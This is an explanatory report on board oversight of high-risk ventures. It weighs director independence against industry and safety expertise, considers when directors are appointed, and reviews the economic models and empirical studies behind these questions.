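# Independent board oversight of high-risk ventures: when directors are appointed and what the chair knows

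## What does a board oversee in a high-risk venture?

A board of directors has final authority over a company or a similar organisation. Directors usually appoint others to run the business day to day. They approve the largest decisions and answer to the owners for the results. Universities and charities have governing boards too. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, point out that boards are older than the rules that now require companies to have them, so they presumably do something useful.

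Outsiders have difficulty seeing exactly what a board does until something goes wrong. After accounting frauds at the American companies Enron and WorldCom, Enron's directors paid investors $168 million, including $13 million of their own money, and WorldCom's directors paid $36 million, half of it their own, according to *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008). The usual remedies after such a failure are to appoint directors who have fewer ties to management or who know more about the business. It is hard to determine whether those remedies work in risky ventures, and whether they work better if adopted early.

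### Directors, chairs and committees

An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the venture or its managers. People can disagree about which ties are material, and governance codes try to narrow the definition. The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) lists circumstances that count against independence: employment by the company in the past five years; a significant business relationship with it in the past three; close family ties to its directors, senior staff or advisers; representing a large shareholder; or more than nine years on the board. A British company can still call such a director independent, but it has to explain why.

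Researchers often have to use a rough measure of board independence. Many studies count "outside directors", people whose main job is elsewhere, which includes the company's own lawyer or banker. Adams and colleagues report that some researchers put such lawyers and bankers in a separate group of "gray" directors. In a start-up, an independent director has to be independent of both the founders and the investors.

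The chair leads the board, sets its agenda and runs its meetings. An independent chair is someone other than the chief executive. The British code also says that the chair should meet the tests of independence when appointed, and that a chief executive should not become chair of the same company. American practice is looser. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart found that 42 per cent of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had an independent chair in 2025.

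Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees, small groups of directors that each cover one subject. An audit committee oversees the accounts and the auditors. Other committees handle pay, board nominations or risk, and risk committees are most common in finance. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes principles of corporate governance, advises that the full board should remain responsible for decisions even when a committee has prepared them.

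### What a board can do

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where *§ 141. Board of directors* of the Delaware Code places every corporation's business under the management or direction of its board, unless the corporation's charter provides otherwise. In practice, the board's most important power is over the chief executive. Under the OECD principles, the board selects the chief executive, monitors their performance and replaces them when necessary. Boards also approve strategy, annual budgets, major capital spending and acquisitions.

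Start-up boards have much the same powers. Ewens and Malenko (2020), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, list hiring and firing executives, approving large budget items, and initiating a sale, a share issue or a liquidation. They stress "initiating" because an investor may have a contractual right to block a sale of the company, but only the board can start one.

Shareholders also limit the board's power. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for companies, notes that some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of shares can in most cases remove any director without giving a reason. A founder who controls the votes can therefore usually end an independent board's authority by removing its directors.

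A board can hardly use its other powers, including the power to dismiss, well without the power to demand information. Outside directors, who do not work at the company, know less about it than directors who do. Adams and colleagues cite a study by Ravina and Sapienza that compared directors' trades in their own companies' shares. Outside directors earned abnormal profits, so they did know something, but insiders earned more. The OECD recommends giving non-executives direct access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and letting them hire outside advisers at the company's expense. In Britain, the chair is responsible for making sure that directors receive accurate, timely and clear information.

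Delaware law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Boards could not function without this protection, but it lets a director who cannot judge a technical report lawfully take management's word for it, which is a large concession when the venture's technology is dangerous.

### Monitoring and advising

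A board's two jobs are to monitor managers, replacing them if necessary, and to advise them on their decisions. A director is monitoring when she asks for the raw test results behind a chief executive's assurance, and advising when she suggests a better supplier for the part that failed. She may do both in one meeting, though the chief executive will probably welcome the advice more than the monitoring.

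Directors seem to prefer setting strategy to monitoring management. In surveys by Demb and Neubauer, which Adams and colleagues summarise, 75 per cent of respondents described their job as setting strategy and overall direction. Only 45 per cent mentioned overseeing top management, and 26 per cent succession or hiring and firing the chief executive. Few of the respondents were American and the surveys date from around 1990, so the exact figures deserve little weight today. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a board with the formal power to monitor may not spend its time doing so.

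Even a diligent board can miss a great deal. Adams and colleagues doubt that boards can often detect wrongdoing directly. They think boards depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press, and that a board's real influence comes indirectly, from choosing the auditor and controlling what managers must report. The same presumably holds for technical danger. Part-time directors will not find a cracked weld themselves, but they can insist that inspectors have a way to report one to the board.

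### High-risk ventures and the trouble with profit

In this report, a high-risk venture is a company, project or programme whose failure can be large, hard to reverse or harmful to people outside it. Examples include a dam, a new airliner, a big bank and a trial of an untested drug. A restaurant is a risky investment but not a high-risk venture in this sense, because its owners and lenders bear most of the loss if it closes and another restaurant can open in the same place. Some high-risk ventures have a conventional board. Others have a project board or share oversight with a specialised body, such as the data monitoring committee that reviews a clinical trial's results as they accumulate.

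Most research on boards measures success by profit or share price, but both are poor measures for high-risk ventures. Losses that fall on outsiders may not appear in the company's accounts, and shareholders can generally lose no more than they put in. If a company worth $1 billion causes $20 billion of damage, its shares can fall only to zero, as they would after $1 billion of damage.

Oversight is harder to judge by results when disasters are rare. Suppose that well-overseen ventures have a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year and badly overseen ones a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, about 90 per cent of the well-overseen ventures and 82 per cent of the badly overseen ones will have had no disaster. Most of the badly overseen ventures will therefore look sound, and those that spent less on safety may look especially successful. Share prices are forward-looking and could in principle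 reflect the extra danger, but only if investors can see it, and only to the extent that shareholders would bear the losses.

Ordinary business noise adds a further difficulty. Hermalin and Weisbach describe research on boards with three equations, simplified here by leaving out the time lags:

a = φc + ε

p = βa + η

c = μp + ξ

Here c is a characteristic of the board, such as its share of outsiders; a is something the board does, such as dismissing the chief executive; and p is the firm's performance. The coefficients φ, β and μ give the strength of each link, while ε, η and ξ stand for all other influences. A study that relates the board's make-up directly to profit is estimating p = β(φc + ε) + η, which includes the noise from two links, ε and η. So many things affect a company's profit that the effect of occasional board meetings would be hard to detect even if it were real. In the studies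 they surveyed, Hermalin and Weisbach found little sign that firms with more outside directors performed better.

Studies of what boards do have found more. Weisbach's 1988 paper, which the survey covers, showed that a chief executive's departure was more closely tied to poor results where outsiders dominated the board. For high-risk ventures, the informative outcomes are likely to be similar, such as whether the board replaced a failing manager, delayed a launch or heard about a defect in time, along with accidents and near misses where there are enough to count.

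### Three kinds of expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge relevant to the venture's work, such as developing a new type of nuclear reactor. It comes in at least three kinds, and a director may well have only one of them.

Industry experience is knowledge of the business. A former head of an electricity company would know who buys reactors, how long they take to build and when a contractor's schedule is unrealistic. Technical safety knowledge is an understanding of how the technology can fail. An engineer who has spent a career analysing cooling failures could read the company's accident analysis and find the assumption its conclusion depends on. The third kind is experience of governing regulated hazards, which a former nuclear regulator or a former chair of a chemicals company's safety committee would have. She may not be able to check the engineer's calculations, but she knows how warnings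 get lost on their way up an organisation and what it takes to stop work that is already behind schedule.

Ordinary recruitment does not aim at knowledge of how a hazardous technology fails or how to govern one. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of the directors who joined S&P 500 boards in 2026 were current or former chief executives and 27 per cent came from finance. A chief executive from the same industry brings industry experience, but neither background by itself implies that knowledge. In studies of "expert directors", the term mostly refers to experts in the industry or in finance, so it would be a mistake to read the findings as if they were about safety engineers.

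### When is an appointment early?

An appointment can be early by one clock and late by another, and three clocks are in common use.

What a board can oversee depends partly on the stage of the venture. The design stage matters most for oversight, because the main technical and contractual choices are not yet fixed and costly to reverse. In a nuclear project, a director who arrives then can still question the choice of reactor, while one who joins after the concrete is poured can question only the schedule and the budget. For start-ups, stage is usually measured by financing round. Ewens and Malenko followed 7,780 American start-ups with venture capital backing between 2002 and 2017 and found that independent directors joined the median board after the second financing. At that point they typically held a tie-breaking vote between founders and investors, and they largely mediated between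 the two. Those who joined later had more experience as executives and on public company boards, and acted more as advisers. Financing rounds are only a rough stand-in for the design stage, though. A software company may rebuild its product after its third round, while a drug company may have settled on its molecule before the first.

A director's independence may also depend on whether they joined the board before or after the current chief executive took office. A director who was already on the board may have helped choose the chief executive, while one who joined afterwards may owe the seat to that person. The share of directors who joined afterwards, known as co-option, is used to measure the chief executive's influence. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a chief executive who performs well becomes hard to replace and uses that bargaining strength to get a less independent board. Investors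 seem to value directors who joined afterwards less. In an early version of their work on directors who died suddenly, Nguyen and Nielsen (2009) found that share prices fell less when the independent director who died had joined under the current chief executive.

Finally, a director's appointment can be dated relative to the venture's first serious failure. Directors who join before it have a chance to prevent it, while those who join later are often brought in as part of the repair and must deal with staff, regulators and customers who have just learned that the danger is real.

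A safety engineer might join the reactor company's board in its eighth year, after the design is fixed, a year before a new chief executive takes over and three years before the first accident. She joins late in the company's development but early relative to the new chief executive and the accident. Two studies of "early" directors could therefore put her in opposite groups without either being wrong.

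### The selection problem

Ventures choose directors to suit their circumstances. A firm in trouble appoints experts, so a careless comparison of firms makes it look as if the experts caused the trouble. In the notation above, this is the third equation, in which performance shapes the board.

Comparing failure rates at firms with and without expert directors can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Of 200 firms, 100 are in trouble and 100 are sound. Sixty of the troubled firms and 20 of the sound ones appoint an expert director. Over the next year, 30 per cent of the troubled firms and 5 per cent of the sound ones fail, and the experts make no difference. Of the 80 firms with experts, 19 fail, or 24 per cent. Of the 120 without, 16 fail, or 13 per cent. The experts appear to do harm only because troubled firms are more likely to appoint them. If the experts instead prevented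 a third of the failures at their firms, the rate there would drop to about 16 per cent, which is still higher than at the firms without them.

Firms tend to add independent directors after poor results, and Hermalin and Weisbach think this can make the directors look less effective than they are. The bias can also make directors look too good. Adams and colleagues note that better accounting goes together with certain kinds of audit committee, but a firm determined to improve its accounts may change its accounting practices and its committee in the same year. Departures are just as hard to interpret. Firms that unexpectedly lose an independent director go on to have worse results, more lawsuits and more restated earnings. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* compares these cases with departures caused by a director's death, and the comparison suggests that most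 of the directors who left had anticipated the trouble.

Researchers can reduce the problem with several study designs. One uses firm fixed effects to compare each firm with itself over time. This controls for anything about the firm that stays constant, such as its industry or a cautious founding culture, but not for trouble that begins in the year the new director joins. Adams and colleagues add that the method can mislead when firms face different trade-offs, so that a change that helps one would hurt another.

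A rule change can come much closer to showing cause and effect than a simple comparison of boards, because it forces some firms to alter their boards regardless of their circumstances. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used US regulations that required some companies to add outside directors. Performance improved at firms that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened at firms where information was hard to get. These results, however, concern directors whom companies had to appoint.

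The remaining design uses unexpected departures, mainly sudden deaths, which have nothing to do with the firm's prospects. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, studied how share prices moved when directors of US companies died suddenly between 1994 and 2007. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011), 108 of the 229 directors who died were independent, and the firms of those 108 lost 0.85 per cent of their value on average, or about $35 million each. Nguyen and Nielsen also used director fixed effects to separate the value of independence from the value of a particular person's skill. Their study is probably the cleanest evidence that independent directors are worth something to shareholders. But it measures value by share price, so it doesn't show what those directors were worth to people living downstream of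 the dam.

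## Why can independence and expertise pull against each other?

On the board of a dangerous venture, an expert director can follow the engineers' argument, and one with no ties to the chief executive has little to lose by rejecting it. But economists have found reasons why a board may have to give up some independence to use its expertise. Most of these reasons concern the chief executive, who decides much of what the directors hear and often has a say in choosing them.

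### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, assume that a chief executive has information about the firm that the directors need and can get only from him. He welcomes their advice because it makes the firm more valuable, but he dislikes their monitoring because he also values control and would sometimes choose a project that the shareholders would not. The shareholders first decide how independent the board will be. The chief executive then decides whether to share what he knows, and the board decides how closely to monitor him.

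If he shares his information, he gets better advice. He also faces closer monitoring, since directors who understand a project are in a better position to overrule him on it. In much simplified notation, he shares what he knows if

A > mB

Here A is the value of better advice to the chief executive, B is the value he places on getting his own way, and m is the increase in the chance that the board overrules him once it has the information. A more independent board has a higher m. Suppose that A is 2 and B is 10. If sharing the information raises the chance of being overruled by 10 percentage points, he expects to gain 2 and lose 1, so he shares it. If it raises the chance by 30 points, he expects to lose 3, so he keeps quiet. The more independent board then gives poorer advice and monitors with less information. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a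 board that is friendly to management.

The argument depends on the chief executive's control over information. If directors can question the engineers themselves, or receive the inspectors' reports directly, he can't punish a tough board by keeping quiet. The argument also depends on his wanting advice. For a founder who thinks he understands the technology better than any director, A is close to zero, and a friendly board will learn little more from him than a tough one.

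Separating monitoring from advising may also help. Adams and Ferreira compare single boards with the two-tier system, in which a supervisory board sits above a management board. A chief executive can speak more freely to an adviser who has no power over his job. Adams and colleagues describe another model, by Graziano and Luporini, in which a large shareholder monitors the chief executive but also gains privately from certain strategies. In that model, too, it can help to keep the monitor out of decisions about strategy.

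Even where the argument holds, it shows only which board is best for shareholders. People living below a dam gain little from advice that makes the dam more profitable and a great deal from a board that will halt construction. They also lose if that board never hears about a crack in the dam, so they have an even stronger interest than the shareholders in information reaching the board without going through the chief executive.

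A chief executive may also respond to a tough board by going ahead with a bad project. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and co-authors in which only the chief executive can see how good a project is. If the board will dismiss him for not taking on a project, he may take on a bad one to keep his job. A board that judges its chief executive by whether the rocket launches on time could create this incentive.

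### When directors judge their own advice

Advice can weaken monitoring even if the chief executive hides nothing. In the model of Chen (2008), in *The Monitoring and Advisory Functions of Corporate Boards*, a firm that gets no advice from its board earns

π = a − C

where a is the chief executive's ability and C is the cost of whatever he does for his own benefit, such as building an empire. The board infers his ability from the profit. He therefore holds C down, because he wants to look able and keep his job. If the board advises him, profit becomes

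π = b − C

where b is the board's own ability. The result now contains no information about the chief executive, so he has no reason to hold back and pushes C to its maximum. Chen concludes that a board should advise only if it is skilled enough to make up for that loss. Adams and Ferreira, by contrast, treat advice as always good for the firm.

Helping to make a decision makes it harder for directors to monitor that decision, even if they have no ties to management. A director who helped to choose a reactor's cooling system will find it hard to judge whether the engineers chose well, and harder still to tell the board that they did not. Chen's assumption is extreme, since a board's advice rarely replaces everything a chief executive contributes. But Chen tested the model on independent directors who were executives elsewhere and found signs of weaker monitoring at their firms, together with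 better performance.

Expertise can also strengthen independence. Wagner (2007), in *Director independence as strategic behavior*, calls a board loyal if it approves a project that benefits the chief executive but loses money for shareholders. In his model, chief executives can obtain this loyalty more easily from less competent boards, but they also have a reason to want competent directors, who help them make better decisions. Wagner (2011), in *Board independence and competence*, attributes competent directors' value to their better information about the quality of projects. If a chief executive who influences appointments has filled the board with people who know little about the business, their ignorance may be a sign that they are not very independent.

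### How success weakens the board

The second classic model explains how a board loses its independence over time. In Hermalin and Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), the board first revises its estimate of the chief executive's ability based on the firm's performance. It then either dismisses him or bargains with him over his pay and who will fill vacancies on the board. Next, the directors decide whether to make the effort to investigate him further, which a more independent board is more inclined to do. They then keep or replace him, and the firm earns its final profit.

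Further investigation can only increase a chief executive's risk of dismissal, so he wants a board that is less likely to investigate. His bargaining power depends on how able he seems compared with his possible successors. After a run of good results, he is hard to replace and can ask for more pay, friendlier directors or both.

Directors will generally give up some independence before they agree to much extra pay. They regard their present degree of independence as the best one, and a small move away from the best point does little harm. If the board's loss from moving a distance x from that point is x², a move of 0.1 means a loss of only 0.01, while a pay rise of 0.1 costs the full 0.1.

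The original model has a single round of bargaining. Over several rounds, each new board might regard its own make-up as the best, so the next small concession would seem minor too. If each board measured the loss from its own position, ten moves of 0.1 would add up to a loss of 0.1, whereas the first board would have put the loss from the same overall change at 1.

These models predict that a board will be most independent when the chief executive is new and less so as he succeeds, and that independent directors will arrive after poor results. Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, found broadly this pattern in data on American companies from 1920 to 2011, though Adams and colleagues cite a smaller study that found no significant link between a chief executive's tenure and the share of outsiders on the board.

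Monitoring can slacken even if no director leaves. In Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, the board chooses p, the probability that it obtains new evidence about the chief executive's ability. It increases p until

δ(V − μ) = c′(p)

The right side is the cost of a little more monitoring. On the left side, μ is the firm's expected earnings if the board learns nothing new and keeps the chief executive, and V is its expected earnings if the board gets the evidence and can act on it. δ stands for the board's diligence or independence. It is lower if directors are short of time, have close personal ties to the chief executive, or want to avoid trouble that might lose them seats on other boards.

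New evidence is valuable only if it might change the board's decision. For example, a board might expect its chief executive to be no better than a replacement, with a standard deviation of 1 in its estimate. If new evidence would be as precise as what the board already knows, the value of that evidence under Hermalin's formula, V − μ, is about 0.28. If good results then raise the board's estimate of the executive's ability by one standard deviation, that value falls to about 0.03. The same directors now have less than a tenth of their earlier reason to look, even though their principles haven't changed.

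This is sensible if good results are good evidence, but in a high-risk venture they may be weak evidence about the danger. Suppose, as before, that the annual chance of disaster is 1 per cent in a safe operation and 2 per cent in a careless one. A board that starts out thinking the two equally likely should be only about 53 per cent confident of safety after ten years without a disaster. Those ten years may well have made him rich, famous and very hard to replace. His bargaining power grows with his commercial record, and the board may relax its safety oversight because of that record.

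A venture's early years therefore look like a good time to secure independent directors, because an appointed chief executive has little record to bargain with. A founder has a stronger position, because he may be the only person who understands the product and often holds a large block of shares. Adams and colleagues cite research finding that boards were less independent when the chief executive owned more shares, and more independent when the company had reputable venture capital investors. Investors who want independent directors should insist on them before investing.

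### Blind spots, friendships and careers

The models so far treat expertise as better information, but experts from one field may also share its mistakes. Almandoz and Tilcsik developed this argument in *When experts become liabilities* (2016), a study of American community banks. They use "domain experts" to mean directors whose main professional experience is in the firm's own industry.

IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016) describes researchers' interviews with 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants. The researchers identify three dangers of expertise: long experience can make experts less flexible, success can make them overconfident, and other directors may defer to them. One banker boasted that "every deal is doable". The researchers suggest that experts may also hide gaps in their knowledge because everyone expects them to have the answer, while directors from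 outside banking often want a fuller explanation before agreeing.

Shared blind spots limit what a board gains by adding more experts. If two directors each catch 80 per cent of flawed proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 96 per cent. If they miss the same flaws, together they still catch only 80 per cent, and adding more directors with the same blind spots does not raise that figure. Experts trained in the same place, on the same technology, probably miss many of the same flaws. The danger is greatest when the technology is new, because experience with the old technology is a poor guide to how the new one will fail.

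A field may also be small enough for everyone to know one another. Hermalin and Weisbach point out that directors can benefit from being known as expert monitors, but also from being known for not making trouble for chief executives. An engineer who hopes to work in the same industry again has good reason to care about being seen as a troublemaker. Speaking first can also be risky. In a model by Warther that Adams and colleagues describe, each director has a private impression of the chief executive, and one who reports a bad impression may lose her seat if she is in the minority. A board could therefore stay silent even when most of its directors have doubts.

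The same worries arise when companies consider appointing a director with expertise in artificial intelligence. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) summarises a memo warning that such a director may hold AI investments or have relationships with suppliers, and that her colleagues may defer to her and make less effort to learn the subject. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2023) uses the term "authority bias" for a similar risk with directors who bring one narrow kind of expertise.

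Directors who know nothing about a field cannot recognise a bad answer. Suppose a director asks whether the engineers tested a safety valve, and they truthfully reply that it held at one and a half times its working pressure. A director who is a lawyer may be satisfied, but a valve engineer would ask at what temperature, and might learn that nobody had tested it hot. The lawyer has no ties to anyone in the room, but her independence doesn't help here because she doesn't know there is anything to object to.

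Banking also offers a warning about independent boards that lack expertise. EconPol (2024) quotes a commentator who complained that two non-bankers led Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in 2023, and that its board had little banking expertise. One failure cannot show that lack of expertise was the cause. But *Boards of Banks*, which covers 90 countries from 2000 to 2020, found that bank directors commonly were highly independent and had limited banking experience.

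In *Experts on corporate boards* (2016), a summary of their research for LSE Business Review, Almandoz and Tilcsik report a higher risk of failure where the share of bankers on the board was high and the bank faced great uncertainty. Most boards in their sample had at least two bankers among about ten directors. They advise balancing bankers with people from other professions, rather than removing the bankers. That advice seems right, although a single expert among nine laypeople may attract the deference they warn about. Two experts with different training, such as a reactor engineer and a former nuclear regulator, would be less likely to make the same mistake and could challenge each other in terms the other directors might learn to follow.

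### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that managers propose a bad decision, such as an unsafe design, and the board could stop it. Three things have to happen: the relevant information must reach the board, the directors must understand it, and they must act. So

chance of stopping the decision = i × u × s

where i is the chance that the information arrives, u is the chance that the board understands it if it arrives, and s is the chance that the board stops the decision if it understands. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

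| Board | Information arrives (i) | Board understands (u) | Board acts (s) | Chance of stopping the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert insiders | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Independent generalists | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 14% |
| Independent experts | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Independent experts, managers withhold information | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13% |

The expert insiders know almost everything but almost never act on it. The independent generalists would act but seldom see the need. Because the three chances multiply, a board with one low chance may stop few bad decisions even if the other two are high. None of the independent experts' chances is very low, and they stop more than twice as many bad decisions as either of the other boards. But if managers withhold information from them, they become the worst board in the table.

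Managers have most to fear from independent experts. Once a damaging report reaches the board, the chance that it leads the directors to stop the decision is u × s, which is 18 per cent for the expert insiders, 24 per cent for the independent generalists and 64 per cent for the independent experts. A chief executive who wants his project approved can therefore give the generalists every document he has with fairly little risk. Adams and Ferreira's argument about independence also applies to expertise, since both make him reluctant to share information.

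But the independent experts keep their advantage over the expert insiders until he withholds enough to cut the chance that information reaches the independents from 60 per cent to about 25 per cent. A board that can talk directly to the engineers, or that receives an inspector's reports without going through management, could probably keep that chance well above 25 per cent. On these figures, the better response to secrecy is to open another route for information and keep the independent experts.

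The example leaves out false alarms. A board that is quick to act will stop some good decisions, and it will stop more if it acts without understanding them. The example also treats u as fixed, but a blind spot shared by the whole field would lower u for both insiders and independent experts.

### When stopping becomes expensive

The value of stopping a bad decision also depends on when the board does it. Suppose that the unsafe design will cause $100 million of harm if nobody corrects it. Changing the drawings at the design stage costs $5 million, while changing a half-built plant costs $60 million. The expected saving from having the board is

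i × u × s × (harm − cost of reversal)

For independent experts who have enough information, this comes to about $36 million at the design stage and $15 million during construction. Expert insiders at the design stage are also worth about $15 million, so in this example a mediocre board at the start is worth about as much as an excellent one halfway through. Once the plant is complete, reversal might cost $120 million, and even an excellent board's best option would be to keep the design and try to limit the damage.

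Independent experts appointed at the design stage are worth only about $12 million if managers withhold information from them, less than well-informed experts appointed during construction. Even honest managers may have less to tell at the design stage, because nobody has yet run the test that would expose the flaw. If this halves the chance that the information reaches the board, from 60 to 30 per cent, early appointment is still worth more than later appointment, at about $18 million against $15 million, but it is worth less if the chance falls below about 25 per cent. The case for early oversight is therefore weaker for a venture whose dangers will become visible only once it is operating, unless the board can insist on earlier tests.

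A chief executive may be more willing to talk to directors early on, because advice is worth more to him while the main choices are still open. This raises A in the condition for sharing information. Once he has defended those choices to investors and staff, a director's doubts are mostly a threat to him.

The rising cost of reversal also affects whose interests the board serves. Suppose half of the $100 million of harm would fall on people outside the company. During construction, a board that considers only the shareholders compares their $50 million loss with a $60 million repair and keeps building, even though stopping would save $40 million overall. At the design stage, the same board compares $50 million with the $5 million cost of changing the drawings and makes the change, which also protects the people outside the company even though the board didn't consider them.

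## Do independent directors who know the industry oversee better?

A director who has worked in a company's industry may be better at checking its managers because she can see through their excuses, or too lenient because she has made the same excuses herself. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, call the first kind of director an "expert monitor" and the second a "compromised monitor". They tested both ideas on large American companies by looking at how boards policed the accounts, set the chief executive's pay, dismissed him after poor results and judged acquisitions.

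### Who counts as an expert?

Wang and colleagues studied S&P 500 companies between 2000 and 2007. They counted an independent director as an industry expert if she had been an executive or a director at another company in the same industry. They checked this by tracing the directors' careers through more than 13,000 previous employers. On the average board, about a quarter of the independent directors were industry experts.

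The study treated companies as being in the same industry if they shared a two-digit code in the Standard Industrial Classification, an American system for sorting businesses. These codes are broad. Code 37, transportation equipment, covers both bicycles and space vehicles, so a former bicycle executive would count as an expert on the board of a rocket company, while a retired government safety inspector who had never been an executive or a director in the industry would not. The study also leaves out banks and utilities because they are regulated, which excludes most companies that run nuclear power stations.

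### Fewer signs of manipulated accounts

The strongest results concern accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash. A company may properly record a sale before the customer pays, but managers who record sales too early can make a bad year look good. Researchers estimate the accruals they would expect given a company's circumstances and treat any difference from the actual figure, called abnormal accruals, as a possible sign of manipulation. Wang and colleagues measured the size of this difference in either direction, because managers sometimes understate profits in a good year to keep some in reserve. The difference averaged 5 per cent of a company's assets.

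In simplified form, they estimated

abnormal accruals = −0.032E + firm effect + year effect + other influences

where E is the share of the audit committee's independent directors who had industry experience. Raising E from zero to 40 per cent, which takes a company from the bottom quarter of the sample to the top quarter, goes with a fall in abnormal accruals of 0.013, or about a quarter of the average. The firm effect means that the estimate compares each company with itself over time.

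The same increase in E was associated with a 1.6 percentage point lower chance of deliberate misreporting that the company later had to correct, from an average of 8.4 per cent. This evidence is weaker because it only just passes the loosest conventional test of statistical significance and comes from comparing different companies within an industry.

Industry experts on the board as a whole made no significant difference to abnormal accruals. They seem to have helped only when they sat on the audit committee. If the same is true of physical danger, a reactor engineer who joins the board will do little to improve safety oversight if the company puts her on the pay committee.

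Industry experience from the past ten years was associated with lower abnormal accruals, while older experience made no significant difference. Industry experts who had held finance or accounting jobs had about twice the effect of those who had not. But the committee's overall share of financial experts, many from other industries, had almost no effect once the researchers controlled for industry experience. Directors apparently needed to know what normal accounts look like in the company's industry.

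Industry experience was most useful at companies that were hard for outsiders to understand, and in industries where companies resembled one another. Many high-risk ventures are hard to understand, but a venture with a new technology may not resemble anything its directors have worked on. Experience at a conventional nuclear plant might help a director much less on the board of a company developing a reactor with a different fuel and coolant.

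This evidence doesn't show whether the experts caused the improvement, because a company might recruit one as part of wider reforms. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second method, based on the number of companies near each firm's headquarters in the same broad industry that were not direct competitors. Directors tend to live fairly near the companies they serve, so a firm with many such companies nearby has more experts to choose from, whatever the state of its accounts.

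The number of neighbours predicted the number of experts only weakly. The t-statistic was 1.8, equivalent to an F-statistic of about 3.4, and econometricians usually want an F-statistic of at least 10. With such a weak predictor, the method can give very misleading answers. Here it produced an effect five times as large as the original one, which is a reason to distrust the method rather than to believe in a larger effect. The comparison of each company with itself remains the better evidence.

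### Pay, dismissals and acquisitions

Companies with more industry experts on the compensation committee paid their chief executives less. Wang and colleagues estimate that a company where a quarter of the committee's independent directors were experts would pay about 6 per cent less than if none were, after allowing for its size and results. This counts against the idea that industry experts are lenient with chief executives, at least on pay.

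The evidence on dismissals is much less convincing. Wang and colleagues identified 70 chief executives whom boards had forced out, and split the companies at the median share of industry experts. They concluded that boards with more experts were more likely to remove a chief executive who performed poorly. But the coefficient linking profitability to dismissal was nearly the same in both groups, at −2.08 for boards with more experts and −1.88 for boards with fewer. Only the first was statistically significant, and both were close to the threshold. The difference is 0.2, with a standard error of roughly 1.7, so the results are compatible with experts making boards much more willing to dismiss a poor performer, much less willing, or no different. This is a serious gap in the case for expert monitors, because dismissal is a board's most important power.

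Wang and colleagues measured how the buyer's share price moved over the three days around the announcement of each of 762 acquisitions. When a company bought a business in a different industry and none of its independent directors had worked in that industry, its shares did about 2 percentage points worse than in other acquisitions. When half of them had, the difference largely disappeared. Directors with industry experience may have blocked bad deals (monitoring) or helped improve good ones (advice), and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which.

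### When shared experience becomes a tie

Coming from the chief executive's industry can make a director less independent. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, describes a study by Hwang and Kim of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in America by revenue, from 1996 to 2005. Hwang and Kim checked whether formally independent directors had a university, military service, region of origin, academic discipline or industry in common with the chief executive, and classed those with two or more of these ties as "socially dependent".

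In a sample where chief executives' pay averaged $12.8 million, companies paid them $3.3 million less when most directors were both formally and socially independent. Formal independence alone made no significant difference to pay. Chief executives with socially dependent boards were also less likely to lose their jobs.

An industry expert already has one of the two ties that would make her socially dependent. This need not contradict Wang and colleagues' results on pay, because one tie is not enough, and many of the experts they studied may have had no other. But a rocket company whose chief executive is an aerospace engineer from Stanford might do better to recruit an expert who trained in another discipline at another university. Such a director would also be less likely to share the chief executive's blind spots.

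Tung notes that Hwang and Kim did not control for how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office, a factor other researchers have linked to higher chief executive pay. Chief executives may well recruit people like themselves, so some of the apparent effect of shared background could instead come from directors having joined under the current chief executive.

### Independence without industry experience

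Cavaco, Crifo and colleagues (2014), in *Independent directors*, followed 1,313 directors at 108 large listed French companies outside finance between 2006 and 2011. About a quarter of the directors sat on more than one of these boards during the period. The same person might be independent at one company and represent a large shareholder at another, so the researchers could separate independence from personal ability by comparing the same director across boards.

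They borrowed the method from labour economists, who use workers' moves between employers to work out how much of a wage is due to the worker and how much to the firm. A simplified version of their equation is

performance = aI + bE + c(I × E) + director effect + firm effect + year effect

where I is 1 if the director is independent at that company and 0 otherwise, and E is 1 if she has worked in its industry and 0 otherwise. The director effect captures whatever she brings to every board, such as intelligence or confidence. The firm effect does the same for the company.

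For return on equity, which is profit as a share of the shareholders' investment, the estimates were a = −0.028, b = −0.008 and c = 0.038. The average return was 11 per cent. An independent director with no industry experience therefore went with a return 2.8 percentage points lower than a director with neither independence nor experience. For an independent director with industry experience, the total is

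−0.028 − 0.008 + 0.038 = 0.002

which Cavaco and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Industry experience made up for the apparent disadvantage of independence, but did not turn it into an advantage. Return on assets showed a similar pattern.

When the analysis left out the director effects, independence seemed to make no difference. Cavaco and colleagues explain this by showing that the people who became independent directors were generally more able than those with ties to the company, meaning that companies did better with them on the board. Their ability had hidden the disadvantage of being independent. In the study, published in 2017, Cavaco and colleagues still described the overall effect of independence as ambiguous, because good selection and poor information had opposite effects.

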